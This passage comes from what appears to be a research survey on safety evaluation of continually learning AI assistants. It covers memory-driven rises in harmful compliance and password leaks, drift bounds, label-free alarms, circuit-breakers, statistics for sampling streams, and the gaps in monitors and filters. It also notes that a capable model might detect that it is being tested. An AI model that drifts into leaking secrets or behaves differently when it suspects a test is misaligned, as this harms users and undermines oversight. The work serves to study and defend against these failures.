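Al-Tawaha and colleagues carried out the central part of this procedure. Every 200 interactions, they rebuilt each assistant's memory from the start of the stream, then ran the same 40 requests without letting the assistant store them. On two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%. The rate for a short-term memory that favored recent material often stayed between 10% and 20%. They had chosen requests on which at least one design had failed in a pilot run, so these rates don't represent typical requests. Rates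 on randomly chosen requests were lower but also rose as interactions accumulated.

They also tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, with up to 20,000 tokens of memories from routine software work. The 20 test requests were ordinary chores that might expose passwords, such as running a health check. Each password was a unique string, so a program could detect leaks in the reply, a saved file or the tool log without a language model as judge. Leaks increased with memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's leak rate reached 10% (2 of 20 requests) on OpenClaw and 30% (6 of 20) on SecLaw. The sample is small, but the difference between platforms is a reason to test the whole product and not just the model.

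An average over all tasks so far is a sensible way to report total benefit, but it can hide a late decline. *MemGuard* (2026) used this average to measure the usefulness of agents with memory after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of a stream. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks in the first four fifths of a stream and 40% in the last fifth still has an average of 72%. Running a fixed set of tests at each checkpoint would show the agent's current performance.

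Disposable copies solve only part of Chan's problem. If developers keep choosing the memory design that scores best on the same tests, the product will fit those tests even though no copy has learned from them. Evaluators can reserve some tests for the final design. A sudden run of harmful requests may also look suspicious to an agent whose memory contains only bookkeeping, so test requests should fit the history in each copy's memory.

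### Report the worst stream as well as the average

Landscape characterization estimates how likely a system is to develop undesirable behavior, measured as the share of streams that go wrong. An average failure rate doesn't measure that share. Suppose 98 of 100 streams end with an ASR of 2% and the other two end with 60%. The average is 3.2%, so the product passes a 5% limit, although two copies in a hundred comply with most harmful requests.

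Evaluators must also report the number of streams they ran alongside the worst result. If 1% of streams go badly wrong, an evaluator who runs 20 has an 18% chance of seeing one, while an evaluator who runs 300 has a 95% chance. The evaluator who runs more streams will therefore usually report a worse result for the same product. Reporting the share of streams above the limit makes the two evaluations easier to compare, and keeping the full record of the worst stream lets developers investigate what happened.

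### Set limits on drift

Barez proposes *drift bounds*, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the state that evaluators tested. Exceeding the bound would automatically trigger a new evaluation. Chen and colleagues suggest a way to measure the distance through behavior. Let b(A₀) be the list of decisions that the release version makes on a fixed set of safety tests, and b(Aₜ) the list for the same agent at time t. Their measure, Boundary Drift, is

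BDₜ = d(b(A₀), b(Aₜ)),

where d is a measure of distance that the evaluators choose in advance, such as the share of decisions that differ.

If the tests consist of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and six decisions change, the drift is 3% whether the agent now fulfills six more harmful requests or refuses six more harmless ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure shows only change, so a practical rule needs separate limits for the two directions. The rule also has to allow for chance, because if two runs of the release version differ on 4% of the requests, a 3% limit will keep triggering evaluations of agents that haven't changed.

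Checks on an update, such as Antonelli and colleagues' perplexity check, can take far fewer resources than a full evaluation. Chan suggests *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether a system treats two related inputs alike, even when nobody has written down the correct answer. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and night, even after the laws change. Chan notes that this method has not yet been applied to continual learning and is unlikely to be sufficient. Such a test would not detect that an assistant had become willing to help with a crime if it was equally willing to help everyone.

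The operator also needs a plan for when a copy crosses the limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a stricter rule: the agent keeps an update only if it improves results on reserved tests, causes no decline on a protected set and can be undone. After a repair, Chen and colleagues would let the agent adapt for a stated number of updates and then repeat the tests, because a copied note or skill could bring the problem back.

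Barez also proposes that developers separate the components responsible for safe behavior from those that learn, and that regulators monitor models continuously. Barez hopes researchers will learn to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal have survived an update, which could reveal damage before a model's answers change. The tools for this don't exist yet, and Barez doesn't describe any of the governance proposals as fully developed.

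### Forecast where a copy is heading

A forecasting monitor learns from stretches of the sandbox streams. Each training example consists of the system's state, the inputs that followed and the behavior evaluators later measured. The monitor would then estimate the probability that a deployed copy will cross a safety limit after, for example, another 500 tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want it to indicate when its forecast is becoming unreliable. As an early example, they cite a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behavior changes as evidence accumulates in its context.

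Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a monitor to predict, from the request and the retrieved memories, whether the next answer would be unsafe. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical office and 98.4% in a university registrar's office. Judging from its overall scores, roughly half its alarms were false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the assistant answer without its memory, but not if a person has to review every alarm. Predicting the next answer is much easier than predicting the next six months, because the monitor already has the material the model will use.

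### Monitor risk without labels

After release, an operator usually doesn't know which answers were wrong. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for image classifiers in this situation. The alarm flags predictions whose uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability the classifier gives the class it predicts, exceeds a threshold.

Some flagged predictions are correct, and some errors escape the flag. As shares of all predictions,

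errors = flagged − flagged but correct + errors not flagged.

The operator can count the flagged predictions, but the other terms on the right require labels. Schirmer and colleagues therefore make an assumption. On average over the stream, the share of predictions that are flagged but correct is no larger than the same share on the original labeled data, f₀, plus the share of errors not flagged. Substituting this into the equation gives

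errors ≥ flagged − f₀.

Suppose that on labeled images from before release, 15% of the classifier's predictions are wrong and another 4% are flagged but correct. If it flags 35% of its predictions after release, then at least 31% are wrong, provided the assumption holds.

The alarm compares this lower bound, averaged over the stream so far, with a limit equal to the original error rate plus a tolerance, which was 5 percentage points in most of the experiments. Both sides of the comparison include a margin for sampling error. An operator who checks an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every batch will eventually get a false alarm by chance. Schirmer and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, whose guarantee covers all the checks together. If the error rate never exceeds the limit, the probability of ever getting a false alarm is at most a level chosen in advance, which they set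 at 20%.

The uncertainty threshold has to change with the classifier. Tent, for example, makes predictions more confident whether or not they are right, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer errors. After each update, the program recalibrates the threshold on 1,000 stored labeled images, so "without labels" means only that the new images are unlabeled.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with four adaptation methods, including Tent and CoTTA. On severely corrupted ImageNet pictures, it sounded within 25 steps for every method. It did not sound on ordinary ImageNet pictures, or on satellite images that changed gradually, where the error rate rose but stayed within the limit. When they made Tent collapse by using a very large step size, the alarm detected this collapse too, even though it relied on the collapsed network's own confidence.

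The alarm worked less well with methods that adapt only the final layer. Their uncertainty scores varied so little at first that the alarm missed severe corruption. A different score, based on how close an image's features were to those of a typical class member, gave a tighter bound. An operator must therefore choose a score that suits the adaptation method. Checking the underlying assumption also requires a labeled test stream.

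The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't prevent missed or late ones. Averaging error over the whole stream can cause a long delay. For example, suppose a classifier has an original error rate of 20% and the limit is 25%. If its error rate stays at 20% for 10,000 batches and it then gets everything wrong, its average error passes 25% only after another 667 batches, and the alarm will sound later still. Restarting the average at intervals would shorten the delay, but the operator would have to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the restarts.

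Applying the method to chatbots would require a different score, since a model can be completely confident while writing a harmful answer. An automated judge could supply one, but its mistakes would have to keep satisfying the same assumption as the chatbot changes. Antonelli and colleagues' judge marked every broken output as harmful, which shows how adaptation can violate that assumption. Human review of a random sample of answers is slower but avoids this problem, and the version of the alarm that uses labels would then apply.

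### How many streams are enough

Answers within a stream share a history, so they are not independent. Suppose an evaluator counts a stream as failed if its copy breaks a safety limit at any checkpoint, and suppose this happens with probability q. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent streams is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q for which that probability is 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

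| Independent streams, none of which failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate per stream |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. Drug regulators use the same approximation for side effects that no trial participant experienced, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If nothing goes wrong in three streams of 100 prompts each, the result is still compatible with a product that goes wrong in more than half of all streams, even though the test used as many prompts as 300 streams of one prompt each.

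If a million people each have their own copy of a system, a 1% bound still allows nearly 10,000 unsafe copies. The bound also holds only if the test streams are a random sample of the streams users will produce. It doesn't cover hostile streams, because an attacker doesn't choose them at random.

An evaluator may instead want the average failure rate per answer. Here the loss of information depends on the *intraclass correlation* ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between streams. At ρ = 0, answers are independent. At ρ = 1, every answer in a stream has the same result. With m answers per stream, statisticians divide the number of answers by the design effect,

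1 + (m − 1)ρ,

to find how many independent answers would be equally informative. For m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so 300 prompts in three streams are worth about 28 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate per answer is about 10%, compared with 1% for 300 independent prompts.

Making the streams longer barely increases the effective number of prompts, which cannot exceed the number of streams divided by ρ. Three streams of 10,000 prompts at the same ρ are equivalent to only 30 independent prompts. Long streams are still needed to find late failures, but estimating how common those failures are requires additional streams.

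The right value of ρ is uncertain. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values in practice between 0 and 0.20, a very wide range. An adapting system can reach the top of that range. Press and colleagues tested SLR, an existing method, on nine equally difficult streams, and its accuracy varied so widely between streams that ρ was about 0.2. Each of those enormous streams therefore gave about as much information about average accuracy as five independent images.

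Ordinary error bars can be badly wrong in this situation. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of results from the same group:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄), summed over all ordered pairs i ≠ j in the same group.

SE₀ is the usual standard error, n the number of answers, sᵢ the score of answer i and s̄ the average score. If one copy has drifted and fails repeatedly, its failures appear together and the sum grows.

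The formula needs many groups and some failures. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 groups for methods of this kind. With fewer, the estimated errors tend to be too small. If no answer fails, every score equals the average and the formula gives an error of zero, but three streams are too few to justify that certainty. When data are scarce, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the groups. If there are no failures, even that model's results depend heavily on the evaluator's assumption about ρ, so the bound per stream is safer to report.

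### What researchers have tried

Experiments have tested the measurement steps, mostly one at a time and on research systems, but the steps for governing a deployed product are still largely proposals.

| Part of the protocol | Tried | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Searching OpenClaw agents for everything they had saved | Mandatory update logs and validity horizons (Barez) |
| Baseline and checkpoints | Paired answers from read-only copies of the memory (Al-Tawaha and colleagues) | The same for systems that combine context, storage and weight updates (Pacchiardi and colleagues) |
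| Streams | Invented office records, real mailboxes, shuffled orders, short simulations of customers | A general sandbox with reacting users and agents that choose their own inputs (Pacchiardi and colleagues) |
| Limits and alarms | Label-free alarms for image classifiers (Schirmer and colleagues), perplexity checks on weight updates | Drift bounds (Barez), Boundary Drift (Chen and colleagues), circuit-breakers for general assistants (Pacchiardi and colleagues) |
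| Forecasts | Predicting the next unsafe answer, predicting behavior within one context | Forecasts over many sessions (Pacchiardi and colleagues) |

### Cost

Chan points out that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having a model that updates every minute, or half the world's adults each having a personal assistant that learns about them. Testing every copy would be impossible in either case.

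Sampling makes the problem smaller because the number of streams needed for a given bound doesn't depend on the number of copies in use. Three hundred streams give the same 1% bound for ten thousand users as for a billion. But with 1,000 tasks per stream and 200 safety tests at each of ten checkpoints, the evaluation still takes 300,000 tasks and 600,000 tests. Testing every stream at the end but only a tenth of them at the earlier checkpoints would cut the tests to 114,000, but would give less information about when failures begin. A developer can reasonably skip most of this for a translation tool that resets after each document.

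### Months of memory

A more difficult problem is that evaluators may be unable to imitate the memory an assistant accumulates over half a year. A program can generate a memory of the right size, but a real one contains long chains of cause and effect. For example, an assistant recommends a supplier in March, the supplier fails in May, and in June the user asks for help hiding the loss from a manager. Generated memories may lack such connections or contradict themselves, and a capable model might infer from this that it is being tested.

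In experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, violation rates were lower on the real Enron mailboxes than on the invented records, but they rose in the same way and the memory designs ranked similarly. Invented streams may therefore be good enough for comparing designs and detecting a trend, but poor for estimating the actual violation rate.

Developers can get closer to that rate by copying real memories. Employees or paid volunteers could use the product for several months before the public does, and evaluators could test copies of their assistants at intervals. As long as this group keeps its head start, no public copy will have adapted for longer than the copies already tested. The method is slow and raises privacy questions, and volunteers may avoid the conversations that matter most for safety. These tests would still provide much better evidence than tests that use a memory written in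 an afternoon.

### Sensitivity to small differences

Forecasting relies on similar states and inputs leading to similar behavior. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that adapting systems may be chaotic, so that a tiny difference grows until prediction becomes impossible. Evaluators can check for this by running a stream of inputs several times unchanged and several times with one message reworded. The unchanged runs measure how much the agent's behavior varies by chance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends repeated runs to separate that variation from real differences between tasks.

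Evaluators can demonstrate sensitivity with one pair of diverging streams, but they can't rule it out, however many pairs stay similar. Chaos would harm forecasting more than the rest of the protocol, because evaluators could still use a large random sample of streams to estimate how many copies will become unsafe, even if nobody can predict which ones. Developers can also reduce sensitivity by design. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive update rules, which bring two slightly different states closer together with each update.

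### Several stable end states

A system may also settle into one of several stable states, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call attractors. An agent that has stored a few refusals may retrieve them, refuse again and store more, while another copy that began by complying becomes more compliant. If every test stream leads to the cautious state, the evaluator will have no evidence that the compliant one exists.

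Starting streams from varied memories and including unusual users makes the tests more likely to find other end states, but can't prove that none remain. The statistical bound helps by limiting how common an undiscovered condition could be among ordinary users. No such bound exists for attackers, which is a good reason to have a circuit-breaker that stops learning when a copy reaches a state unlike any that evaluators have tested.

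### Output filters and readable updates

Some developers may prefer to let a system change freely and filter its answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that filters will remain useful for clearly harmful text, but object that an adapting system can develop new abilities that a filter misses or catches too late. They add that monitors calibrated on the release version may also raise false alarms about behavior the system has since learned to handle properly.

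A filter can be enough when a single answer contains all the evidence of harm, as with instructions for making a bomb. It is much weaker when the harm depends on context, since an address may be harmless in one reply and a privacy violation in another. The password leaks that Al-Tawaha and colleagues looked for could also occur in a file or log even when the visible reply contained no password.

Another option is to allow only updates that people can read and that stay within a fixed size, such as a text file of at most 20,000 words. This has advantages over changing the weights. The operator can inspect the file, block particular entries and restore the release state by deleting it. The size limit also keeps the system from drifting indefinitely, and evaluators can test the system with the file filled to the limit with many kinds of content.

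Readable, bounded updates make an adapting system much easier to test and repair, but someone still has to run the safety tests with the memory in place. Reading an update is not enough to predict its effect. OpenClaw's memory consists of ordinary text files, yet leaks increased as those files filled with routine notes. The lessons that made Zhao and colleagues' agents less safe were also readable, and a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with them.
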